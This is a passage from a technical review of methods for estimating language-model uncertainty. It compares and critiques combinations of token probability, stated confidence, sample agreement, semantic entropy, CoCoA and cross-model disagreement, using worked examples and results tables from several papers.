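The regression has to predict correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence and calibrated answer probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each significantly improved predictions of whether the model would abstain when added to the other. This doesn't show that each would also improve predictions of correctness, and stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than answer probability did.

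Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran an unusually strict test of whether hidden states add information to other signals. Their baseline already combined the answer's text and format, the prompt, token probabilities and agreement among samples. They then added the score of a classifier trained on the hidden states. They tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two cybersecurity tasks. The first was recalling the catalog identifiers of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, where an error meant inventing an identifier. The second was answering multiple-choice questions.

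| Model and task | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Baseline plus hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

The hidden states had the higher AUROC on identifiers but added far less there, partly because a baseline of 0.989 leaves little to gain. The gains are more similar as a share of the remaining distance to 1, at about 14% on identifiers and 16% to 24% on multiple choice. The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full response to its multiple-choice baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Comparing a new signal with a single weak baseline therefore tends to overstate what the signal adds.

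A third test is to compare which errors each signal catches. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. Agreement flags 200 answers as doubtful, 150 of them wrong, and stated confidence does the same. If the two lists share 80 wrong answers and 20 correct ones, flagging everything on either list flags 300 answers and catches 220 errors. That is 70 more errors than agreement caught, but the combined rule also flags 100 more answers, so it should be compared with agreement alone at a looser threshold that also flags 300. If that catches 195 errors, adding stated confidence catches 25 more. The 80 errors on neither list matter most if the system is supposed to stop confident mistakes.

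### Self-verification against likelihood

Self-verification is another name for P(True), which needs an extra pass through the model. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested when that pass is worthwhile, given that likelihood signals come free with the answer. The five open-weight models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model scored every answer option by its log-probability, either averaged over the tokens or summed, and the probability of the winning option served as the likelihood signal. Some of the AUROCs were:

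| Model and dataset | Averaged likelihood | Self-verification | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

Phalod calls self-verification a "conditional confidence signal", meaning that its value depends on the task, the model, the prompt and the baseline. Changing only the prompt's wording moved its score for Qwen 1.5B on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. The regression test uses "conditional" in a different sense. Phalod compares the signals with each other, but a signal that scores lower than another can still add information to it. If self-verification (AUROC 0.667) and summed likelihood (AUROC 0.742) were independent within each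 class, the best mix would reach about 0.78. If their within-class correlation were 0.66, the mix would be no better than summed likelihood alone. The AUROCs alone don't show which case holds.

A plain average of the signals would be risky. For Qwen 7B on ARC-Challenge, averaging self-verification and averaged likelihood with equal weights would lower the AUROC from 0.886 to about 0.83, even if the two were uncorrelated. TinyLlama's self-verification AUROC of 0.363 is further from chance than that of its likelihood signal, but in the wrong direction. A fitted regression could use this signal by giving it a negative weight, but including it in an average with positive weights would make the average worse.

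The comparison with summed likelihood is also flawed because the two signals were sometimes graded on different answers. Self-verification judged the answers that averaged likelihood had picked, while summed likelihood was graded on its own picks. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, self-verification ranked its answers better, yet at 80% coverage (after dropping the least certain fifth) 38.7% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 32.7% for summed likelihood. This may be because summed likelihood picked better answers.

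### Does stated confidence draw on the same exploration as sampling?

Stated confidence and agreement seem worth combining because one is a self-report and the other measures behavior. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether the two signals have separate origins. One possibility is that the model can report an internal belief directly. The other is that it must first write out alternative answers, and the percentage it then states summarizes them, much as semantic entropy summarizes a set of samples.

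The experiment used a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1 and 270 questions on facts and mathematics. To vary its length, the reasoning was cut off at a fixed budget or extended by appending "Wait," to make the model continue. Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With about 220 tokens of reasoning, it reached 0.72, while semantic entropy over ten short answers, which used about as many tokens, reached 0.88. The gap was smaller on factual questions alone, with 0.84 for stated confidence and 0.89 for semantic entropy. Longer reasoning did not make the factual answers more accurate, but it continued to improve the confidence scores.

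In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini read only DeepSeek's reasoning and estimated the answer and its uncertainty. At about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of the confidence signal can be recovered from the text, and that DeepSeek has no direct access to its own uncertainty.

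The first half of that conclusion is too strong. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57. If that is treated as an ordinary correlation in the formula for ρ, the within-class correlation is about 0.35, and a mix of the two scores would reach an AUROC of about 0.90. Two scores can have equal AUROCs without ranking the same answers highly. Some of the difference between them could be noise, such as rounding in the stated percentage, and averaging out that noise would also raise the AUROC, even if neither score contained information the other lacked. The second half of the conclusion fits poorly with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that activations just after an answer help explain stated confidence.

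Adding agreement to stated confidence should therefore help less when a model reasons at length first, because its stated confidence already reflects some exploration. Podolak and Verma did not test such a hybrid. They also scored different answers with the two methods, using semantic entropy for the most common short answer and stated confidence for the answer given after reasoning. In mathematics, 25% of the most common short answers were correct, compared with 56% of the answers given after reasoning.

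### Errors a model repeats with confidence

If a model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer in every sample, with high token probabilities and high stated confidence. All three signals then fail together, and neither reweighting them nor using more elaborate measures of agreement helps. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note that semantic entropy and related measures are all computed from the same table, which records how strongly each sampled answer entails each of the others. To estimate how much information about correctness the table contains, they trained a small neural network to predict from it whether answers were graded correct. In tests with three models and two question-answering datasets, the best existing measure always performed very close to the trained network.

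This suggests that combining several agreement scores from the same samples adds little. But the best measure varied between settings, so choosing the best one for each setting makes existing methods look closer to the ceiling than a user would find them. The ceiling is also only the performance that one network reached by learning from the available data. It was estimated from the table of entailments alone, so it doesn't show what token probabilities or hidden states could add.

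Xue and colleagues get past this limit by sampling answers from a second model, the verifier, and checking whether these entail the first model's answers. Using Llama 3 70B as the verifier raised the AUROC, averaged over the other models, by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. A weighted average of self-agreement and cross-model agreement did nearly as well as a trained network that used both. A verifier could help even when it was weaker than the model it checked.

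Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, study the same idea with a group of similar-sized models. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, ten datasets and 100 questions from each. For every question they measured the average dissimilarity A among the model's own answers, and the average dissimilarity T between its answers and the group's. They treat T − A as the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model, and add it to A:

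$$A + (T - A) = T$$

The model's agreement with itself therefore cancels out, and the combined score is just disagreement with the group. Both scores used ten answers per question. The combined score used two from each of the five models, and self-disagreement used ten from the model itself. With all models and datasets pooled, the AUROC rose from 0.707 for self-disagreement to 0.746 for the combined score. The average gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.02 on TruthfulQA. In a separate test with commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

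Two of the three largest gains, 0.14 on the conversational questions of CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation, are weak evidence. The models got 91% to 97% of those answers right, so each AUROC depends on only three to nine wrong answers. HotpotQA is much better evidence because each model made about 30 to 40 errors. Hamidieh and colleagues also varied the weights of A and T − A, which shows what self-agreement adds once disagreement with the group is known. On the nine datasets other than translation, no weights beat the plain sum by more than 0.025, even though they picked the best weight on the test data.

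More samples from the same model did not close the gap. On TriviaQA, going from five samples to twenty raised the AUROC of self-disagreement by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the model. Using one answer from each of the five models gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.16 higher than using twenty samples from one model. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because when both methods use ten answers, the average gain on TriviaQA in this test is 0.12, three times the figure in the main results. The advantage holds for all five models, as one would expect if each model's errors recur across samples, so that more sampling can't expose them.

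The two groups disagree about when to consult other models. To save computation, Xue and colleagues call the verifier only when self-agreement is in a middle range, and accept or reject the other answers without it. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this accepts the errors a model repeats with confidence. In their data, T − A separated wrong from correct answers best where the model agreed with itself most, including among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement. Xue and colleagues' results partly support the objection. Checking 40% to 49% of the questions captured 70% of the verifier's benefit, but capturing 95% required checking 72% to 87%, so a good part of the benefit came from questions outside the middle range.

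Other models can't expose an error that they share, and models trained on similar data will share some. They can also disagree with a correct answer. This may be why the combined score lowered Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where it was the most accurate of the five models. Disagreement is harder to interpret for summaries, because two good ones can differ widely. Running several models takes longer than running one. On a single graphics processor, collecting the ten answers took 392 seconds with five models and 244 seconds with one, and loading the models accounted for most of the difference.

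## Combining answer probability with agreement between samples

An answer's probability and its agreement with further samples can both be computed without graded answers, so researchers have proposed fixed formulas that combine them without fitting. These formulas measure uncertainty, so unlike with the confidence scores used so far, a higher number means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Semantic entropy and SAR

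Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The tester samples M answers and records the probability of each. A natural language inference model then sorts them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Within each group the tester adds up the probabilities of the different wordings, and finally averages the negative logarithm of the group probability over the samples:

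$$U_{\text{SE}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \sum_{y \in C_i} p(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the question and C_i is the group that contains the i-th sample. In the Chipmunks example, seven of the ten samples were "David Seville", two were "Ross Bagdasarian" and one was "Alvin". The first wording has a probability of 0.51. Suppose the other two have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05. If the inference model classifies the stage name and the real name as equivalent, the first two wordings form a group with a probability of 0.71. The semantic entropy is then −(0.9 ln 0.71 + 0.1 ln 0.05), or 0.61. Without the grouping, it would be 1.09.

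SAR (shifting attention to relevance), which Jinhao Duan and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. It first reweights the tokens within each sample, so that a word whose removal barely changes the meaning has little influence on the sample's probability. It then adds to each sample's probability a share of the other samples' probabilities, larger for more similar samples, and averages the negative logarithms as before. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, write both methods as cases of one formula,

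$$q_i = \sum_{k=1}^{M} s_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h(q_i)$$

where p_k is the probability of sample k, s_ik is its similarity to sample i, and h is typically the negative logarithm.

### Why they can lose to the plain probability

The sum q_i is unreliable because a model can give two wordings of the same answer very different probabilities. For example, two translations with the same meaning might each be 20 tokens long. If every token has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second, the translations have probabilities of about 0.01 and 0.00004. Adding the second probability to the first changes the logarithm by only 0.003, so the agreement barely affects the first translation's score. But adding the first probability to the second lowers the second translation's negative log-probability from 10.2 to 4.5. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the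 samples happen to include the more probable wording.

A separate problem is that averaging over all samples scores the question instead of the answer given. For example, the semantic entropy of the Chipmunks question is 0.61 whether the system returns "David Seville" or "Alvin".

A control in the results of Vashurin and colleagues shows how much this averaging reduces performance. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of the samples without grouping them by meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, it had a PRR of 0.310, compared with 0.409 for the log-probability of the one answer given and 0.356 for semantic entropy. Grouping by meaning thus recovered about half of the PRR lost through averaging.

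### How CoCoA works

CoCoA (confidence and consistency-based approaches) avoids both problems by scoring only the answer that the user will see, y\*. Its first part is a likelihood signal for that answer, such as the negative log-probability:

$$u(y_* \mid x) = -\log p(y_* \mid x)$$

For the second part, the tester samples M further answers and computes how much each differs from y\*, using a similarity s between 0 and 1. The samples' own probabilities play no role here, and neither does their similarity to each other:

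$$U_{\text{cons}}(y_* \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - s(y_*, y^{(i)})\right)$$

The combined score is the product of the two:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y_* \mid x) = u(y_* \mid x) \cdot U_{\text{cons}}(y_* \mid x)$$

"David Seville" has a negative log-probability of 0.67 and agrees in meaning with nine of the ten samples, so its score is 0.67 × 0.1, or 0.07. "Alvin" scores 3.00 × 0.9, or 2.70. Vashurin and colleagues also test versions in which u is the log-probability per token (which they call perplexity) or the mean token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary at each position.

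The first version of the paper called the product a heuristic choice. Later versions, one of them titled *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, start from a decision rule long used in machine translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, where ℓ(y\*, y′) is the loss from answering y\* when y′ would have been right, and the model's own distribution supplies the probability of each y′:

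$$R(y_*) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\ell(y_*, y')\right]$$

The expected loss R of the chosen answer can serve as its uncertainty. If ℓ is 0 for an identical answer and 1 for any other, R equals 1 − p(y\*|x), which ranks answers as their probability does. If ℓ is the dissimilarity 1 − s, R is the expected dissimilarity, and the average over M samples estimates it. Multiplying this loss by u(y\*|x) makes R the product of u(y\*|x) and the expected dissimilarity, because u(y\*|x) does not depend on y′.

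This is a good reason to tie both parts to the answer given, but it only weakly supports multiplying them, because starting with a loss of u + (1 − s) would lead to the sum by the same steps. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that their paper contains no formal theoretical statements. The framework also treats the model's distribution as the truth, so an error that recurs in every sample has almost no expected loss.

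### Gains over each part

Vashurin and colleagues tested the base versions of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B), which had not been trained to follow instructions. The tasks were question answering (TriviaQA, CoQA, the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, and GSM8K), translation into English from French and German, and one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum). The researchers graded MMLU and GSM8K by accuracy, the translations with COMET (a trained translation metric), and the rest with AlignScore (a model that measures whether one text supports another). The PRR covers only the first 50% of rejections, because any score would look good if nearly everything were rejected.

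The table shows the PRRs for greedy decoding, where the model picks the most probable token at every step. "Agreement" is U_cons alone, and "CoCoA" is the version that uses the sequence probability.

| Model and task | Sequence probability | Agreement | Semantic entropy | SAR | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, questions | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.356 | 0.414 | 0.451 |
| Llama, translation | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.343 | 0.455 | 0.519 |
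| Llama, summaries | 0.328 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Mistral, questions | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.423 | 0.462 | 0.509 |
| Mistral, translation | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.327 | 0.435 | 0.497 |
| Mistral, summaries | 0.287 | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.094 | 0.330 |
| Falcon, questions | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.439 | 0.481 | 0.511 |
| Falcon, translation | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.348 | 0.458 | 0.505 |
| Falcon, summaries | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.257 |

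Semantic entropy scores lower than the plain sequence probability in all nine rows. SAR scores clearly higher than the sequence probability on translation, about the same on questions and lower on summaries. CoCoA has the highest PRR in every row. Its average gain is 0.07 over the sequence probability and about 0.04 over the best single signal in each row, including the per-token and entropy versions. On questions, the gain over the best single signal is only 0.01 to 0.03. This second baseline is strict because the best signal is chosen using the test results.

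Oddly, agreement is almost useless by itself for Llama's summaries, yet multiplying it by the sequence probability predicts errors better than the sequence probability alone. By the two-signal formula given earlier, a useless signal with a positive weight can help only if its errors are negatively correlated with the other signal's. Length might be the cause, because a longer summary has a lower probability but may also have more in common with the other samples.

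Vashurin and colleagues give no error bars and argue that three models and seven datasets amount to 21 independent runs. But the three models answered the same questions, so the runs are not fully independent, and a gain of 0.014 could plausibly disappear on new questions. The much larger gains on translation are less likely to disappear.

A variant called CoCoA Light needs no sampling after training. A small neural network predicts the average dissimilarity from the activations in a middle layer, and this prediction replaces U_cons. Training the network requires samples but no grades. Averaged over the nine rows, CoCoA Light has a PRR of 0.428, compared with 0.440 for the full method and 0.368 for the sequence probability, so it keeps about five-sixths of the gain.

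### Cases without a gain

Greedy decoding was the most favorable setting for CoCoA. Vashurin and colleagues also tested it on the most probable of several samples and on the sample most similar to the others. Across these three settings, three likelihood signals and nine combinations of model and task, CoCoA does worse than its likelihood part alone in three of 81 comparisons. When the answer is the most probable sample, CoCoA lowers the PRR of per-token probability on Llama's summaries from 0.458 to 0.450. When the answer is the sample most similar to the others, it lowers the PRR of sequence probability on Falcon's summaries from 0.170 to 0.154, and that of token entropy on Mistral's translations from 0.496 to 0.486.

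CoCoA does worse than the better of its two parts in 11 of the 81 comparisons. The worst case is Falcon on GSM8K when the answer is the most probable sample. Agreement alone has a PRR of 0.626, the sequence probability has 0.343, and their product has 0.529. The sequence probability is probably weak here because of how the answer is chosen. The most probable sample tends to be short, and a short answer to a mathematics problem may skip the working. Falcon's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% with greedy decoding to 20.5% in this setting. The per-token version of CoCoA had a much higher PRR than the product, at 0.647.

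The choice of similarity function matters as much as the decision to combine. The main results use a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and returns a graded similarity. For Mistral on translation, CoCoA has a PRR of about 0.50 with the cross-encoder, 0.45 with ROUGE-L, 0.40 with an inference model and 0.37 with AlignScore. The AlignScore result is slightly below the 0.383 for sequence probability alone. The order is the same for Llama. An inference model may be too coarse for this task, because nearly all sampled translations of a sentence entail each other.

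The inference model was often the best of the four on question answering, and AlignScore was usually the best on summaries. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that AlignScore suits longer texts because it compares them in chunks. But AlignScore also graded the summaries, which could inflate its result there. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because AlignScore also graded the answers on CoQA and TriviaQA and had no such advantage there.

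### Product or sum

Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two parts, but the sum did worse. They attribute this to the sum ignoring how the parts interact. A simpler explanation is that the parts are on different scales. Suppose answer A has a negative log-probability of 12 and a dissimilarity of 0.1, while answer B has 9 and 0.8. The sums are 12.1 and 9.8, so A is ranked as more uncertain even though B has a much higher dissimilarity.

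| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.2 | 7.2 | B |
| Sum | 12.1 | 9.8 | A |
| Sum after dividing the log-probability by 20 | 0.70 | 1.25 | B |

The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so in the plain sum it can't outweigh a difference of 3 in log-probability. Dividing the log-probability by any number above about 4.3 reverses the sum's ranking, which then matches the product's. Rescaling doesn't change the product's ranking, because the product's logarithm is log u + log U_cons, and multiplying u or U_cons by a constant adds the same amount to this logarithm for every answer.

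The earlier figure of 0.83 for the sum of two independent signals, each with an AUROC of 0.75, assumed equal spreads. If the first signal has 20 times the spread of the second, the formula for two signals gives the sum an AUROC of only 0.76. A difference that large is plausible for log-probabilities of whole translations, so scale alone could remove most of the gain from adding. Scale should matter less for the per-token version, because its typical values (0.2 for tokens with a probability of 0.8, 0.5 for 0.6) are already comparable to a dissimilarity. The ablation adds the two parts without standardizing them, so it can't separate the effect of scale from that of interaction. Separating them would require standardizing both parts on the fitting data before adding them.

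The product and the sum would still differ somewhat even if both parts were on the same scale. If both run from 0 to 1, an answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same product as one with 0.3 and 0.3, but a much higher sum (1.0 against 0.6). The product is low if either signal strongly supports the answer, and it is zero if every sample matches the answer exactly, however improbable the answer was. This is useful when unusual wording makes a correct answer improbable, but harmful when the model keeps repeating a mistake.

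Vashurin and colleagues report similar results from another ablation, which replaced the log-probability with an ordinary probability. One would expect this mainly for short answers or per-token scores. For answers A and B above, 1 − p is 0.99999 and 0.9999, so multiplying by it would barely change the dissimilarity.

A more cautious rule takes the larger of the two uncertainties, so an answer counts as uncertain if either one is high. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, suggest this rule for high-risk uses but don't test it. It too needs rescaled inputs. If the uncertainty is 12 from log-probability and 0.1 from sample agreement, the rule just returns the log-probability value.

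### A comparison on a smaller model

In October 2025, Hobelsberger and colleagues compared CoCoA with stated confidence, sequence probability and agreement between samples. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on four datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, without its unanswerable ones), TriviaQA and GSM8K. Most scores come from about 500 answers per dataset, or 310 on SQuAD. Stated confidence also appears in a version that weights the percentages from five samples by whether each sample gave the majority answer. The AUROCs were:

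| Dataset | Stated confidence, one sample | Stated confidence, five samples | Agreement, five samples | Sequence probability | CoCoA, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 | 0.636 | not reported | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.736 | not reported | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. But it hardly improves on sequence probability at ranking answers, and sequence probability needs no extra samples. CoCoA's AUROC is 0.014 higher on BoolQ and 0.008 higher on SQuAD, the same on TriviaQA, and 0.052 lower on GSM8K. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.017 on BoolQ, 0.018 on SQuAD and 0.012 on GSM8K. Only the GSM8K difference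 is then clearly larger than chance would explain. CoCoA also never scored highest in a 2026 comparison described in the section on trained combiners.

The loss on GSM8K fits a limitation that Vashurin and colleagues mention, which is that general similarity measures can miss small errors in exact reasoning. The similarity model may score two worked solutions as nearly identical when they differ only in the final number.

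The comparison with stated confidence and agreement is less direct because those methods scored different answers from the other two. On TriviaQA, about 50% of the answers they scored were correct, compared with 61% for the other two methods. Agreement also used half as many samples as CoCoA and measured the similarity among all the samples instead of their similarity to one answer.

The evidence for CoCoA is stronger on calibration. Its ECE was lower than that of the sequence probability on SQuAD (0.062 against 0.122), GSM8K (0.081 against 0.104) and BoolQ (0.160 against 0.203), but higher on TriviaQA (0.167 against 0.147). These figures depend on how Hobelsberger and colleagues converted both scores to numbers between 0 and 1. They assigned a confidence of 1 to the lowest uncertainty in the dataset and 0 to the 98th percentile, and interpolated linearly between them. An answer with an uncertainty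 of 3 would get a confidence of 0.7 if the scale ran from 0 to 10, and 0.9 if it ran from 0 to 30. Adding harder questions to the dataset would therefore change the confidence in existing answers, and part of CoCoA's advantage may come from how its scores are distributed.

Hobelsberger and colleagues also tried accepting only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8. On TriviaQA this raised accuracy from 61% to 87% and kept 53% of the answers, and on GSM8K it raised accuracy from 68% to 89% and kept 39%. They don't report the accuracy from using sequence probability to select the same share of answers. Given the AUROCs, it would probably be about the same on TriviaQA and higher on GSM8K.

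## Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples

Combining stated confidence with agreement requires only the model's text output, unlike CoCoA. The two signals also have different weaknesses. A model may state 95% confidence for nearly every answer, and agreement can't rank questions whose samples all match.

### Two formulas from 2023

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced BSDetector, which scores one fixed answer in two ways. For agreement, it samples k further answers (five in their tests) with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and compares each with the original:

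$$o_i = 0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,r_i, \qquad O = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i$$

Here s_i is a similarity score from an inference model, based on whether sample i contradicts the answer, and r_i is 1 if sample i exactly matches the answer and 0 otherwise. Chen and Mueller added r_i because inference models can be unreliable on one-word answers.

For the self-assessment S, the model answers two follow-up questions about whether its answer was correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. Chen and Mueller chose these options because a request for a number from 0 to 100 nearly always produced one above 90. The final score is a weighted average with fixed weights:

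$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

Suppose the samples for the Chipmunks question have an average similarity of 0.9 to "David Seville" and 70% match it exactly. Then O is 0.86. If the model replies "correct" once and "not sure" once, S is 0.75 and C is 0.83.

The tests used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on two sets of school mathematics problems, a set of commonsense questions and TriviaQA. BSDetector had a higher AUROC than self-assessment alone, agreement alone and, where available, token probability. But the agreement baseline also lacked BSDetector's step-by-step prompt and exact-match term, so its lower AUROC was not due only to the missing self-assessment.

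Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked for a percentage with every sample. The original answer has a stated confidence P₀, and each of K further samples has its own, P_i. A sample contributes

$$c_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_0 + P_i}{2} & \text{if it gives the original answer} \\[2mm] 1 - P_i & \text{if it gives another answer} \end{cases}$$

and the score is the average of the K contributions. A confident sample with a different answer therefore lowers the score most. If the model states 90% every time and a share a of the samples match, the score is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. This ranks answers exactly as agreement does. The hybrid can only improve on agreement if the stated percentages vary, and in these tests most of them fell between 80% and 100%.

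With five samples, the hybrid's average AUROC over five datasets was 0.745, compared with 0.730 for agreement and 0.564 for stated confidence. Almost three-quarters of the gain over agreement came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, where AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.662. On GSM8K and law questions, the hybrid scored slightly lower than agreement. The hybrid improved calibration more, lowering the average ECE from 0.187 to 0.148.

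A better prompt sometimes helped more than combining the two signals. On questions about dates, the hybrid scored 0.688, while a single prompt asking for several guesses and a probability for each scored 0.763. Xiong and colleagues note that a fairer hybrid would have used that prompt to get its stated confidence.

### Two samples from a reasoning model

Sampling a reasoning model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, because every extra sample is another long chain of thought. Del and colleagues tested how useful a few samples are with three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1. Of the 17 tasks, three were in mathematics, eight in other sciences and six in a group labeled humanities, which includes law and business. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice.

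Each sample ends with an answer and a percentage. The tester grades the most common answer, â, with ties broken at random. Agreement is the share of samples that give â, and stated confidence is the average percentage among those samples. The hybrid is the plain average of agreement and stated confidence.

Del and colleagues generated ten samples per question. For each sample count K they repeatedly drew K of the ten without replacement, computed the AUROC over all questions in a task, and averaged over tasks and models. The results were:

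| Tasks | Samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Hybrid | Gain over the better signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.713 | – | – | – |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.108 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 | 0.070 |
| Other sciences | 1 | 0.738 | – | – | – |
| Other sciences | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.044 |
| Other sciences | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 | 0.037 |
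| Humanities | 1 | 0.685 | – | – | – |
| Humanities | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.045 |
| Humanities | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.044 |

The headline gains are 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other groups. These compare two samples with one, and are larger than the gains in the last column. When the methods used the same number of samples (two, five or eight), the hybrid still came first on all 17 tasks, averaged over the models. With two samples, it also beat both single signals with eight samples on 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were law, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics problems).

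This is good evidence that long reasoning does not make agreement redundant, as the work of Podolak and Verma had suggested it might. The evidence that mathematics is special is much weaker. At two samples, the three mathematics tasks had these AUROCs:

| Task | Questions | Stated confidence | Agreement | Hybrid | Gain over the better signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 1,351 | 0.811 | 0.661 | 0.855 | 0.044 |
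| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.719 | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.058 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0.672 | 0.826 | 0.895 | 0.069 |

Stated confidence was the better signal on the first two tasks, and agreement was better on AIME. The hybrid's average gain was 0.108 over stated confidence alone, but 0.057 over the better signal for each task. Without AIME, the gain over stated confidence is 0.051, close to the figures for the other two groups. AIME has only 60 problems but makes up a third of the mathematics average. gpt-oss-20b answered about 96% of those problems correctly, so its AUROC on AIME depends on two or three wrong answers.

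The confidence prompt also lowered the baseline's score in mathematics. It told the model to treat its answer as fixed and report its confidence in it. In a separate comparison of prompts, a plain request for a percentage raised the single-sample AUROC in mathematics from 0.694 to 0.732. The best of several prompts that had the model reread and judge its reasoning in a second pass reached 0.738. Both scores are well below the two-sample hybrid's, but a better prompt would probably have narrowed the gap.

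The reported error bars at eight samples understate the uncertainty, partly because the questions stay fixed. Any two draws of eight samples from the pool of ten also share at least six, so their results vary less than those from fresh sets of samples would.

### Ties and the changing answer

With two samples, agreement can only be 1 if the answers match or 0.5 if they differ. If a question has one right answer and the samples differ, at most one of them is right, so a random choice between them is right at most half the time. Disagreement is therefore a strong warning sign, however well calibrated the model is.

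Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice and the two answers differ on 100. Choosing one answer at random from each differing pair gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Of the 900 matching pairs, 850 are right and 50 are wrong. If we compare every right answer with every wrong one, agreement alone ranks the right answer higher in 47% of comparisons, ranks it lower in 3%, and ties in the other 50%, for an AUROC of 0.72. If stated confidence orders 70% of the ties correctly, the AUROC rises to 0.82. These invented figures are close to the actual ones for mathematics, 0.706 and 0.842, so breaking ties can explain most of the hybrid's gain over agreement at two samples.

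The graded answer changes with the sample count. This does not affect the comparison between one sample and two, because choosing at random between two samples is equivalent to drawing one, and accuracy in mathematics was 89.6% with either. With eight samples, the majority answer was right 91.9% of the time. The change was largest for the DeepSeek model on AIME, from 66.1% to 75.2%. A majority vote removes many of the errors the model makes only occasionally, which agreement detects most easily, and leaves the errors it repeats. Grading one fixed answer throughout would therefore probably show a larger benefit from extra samples than the table shows.

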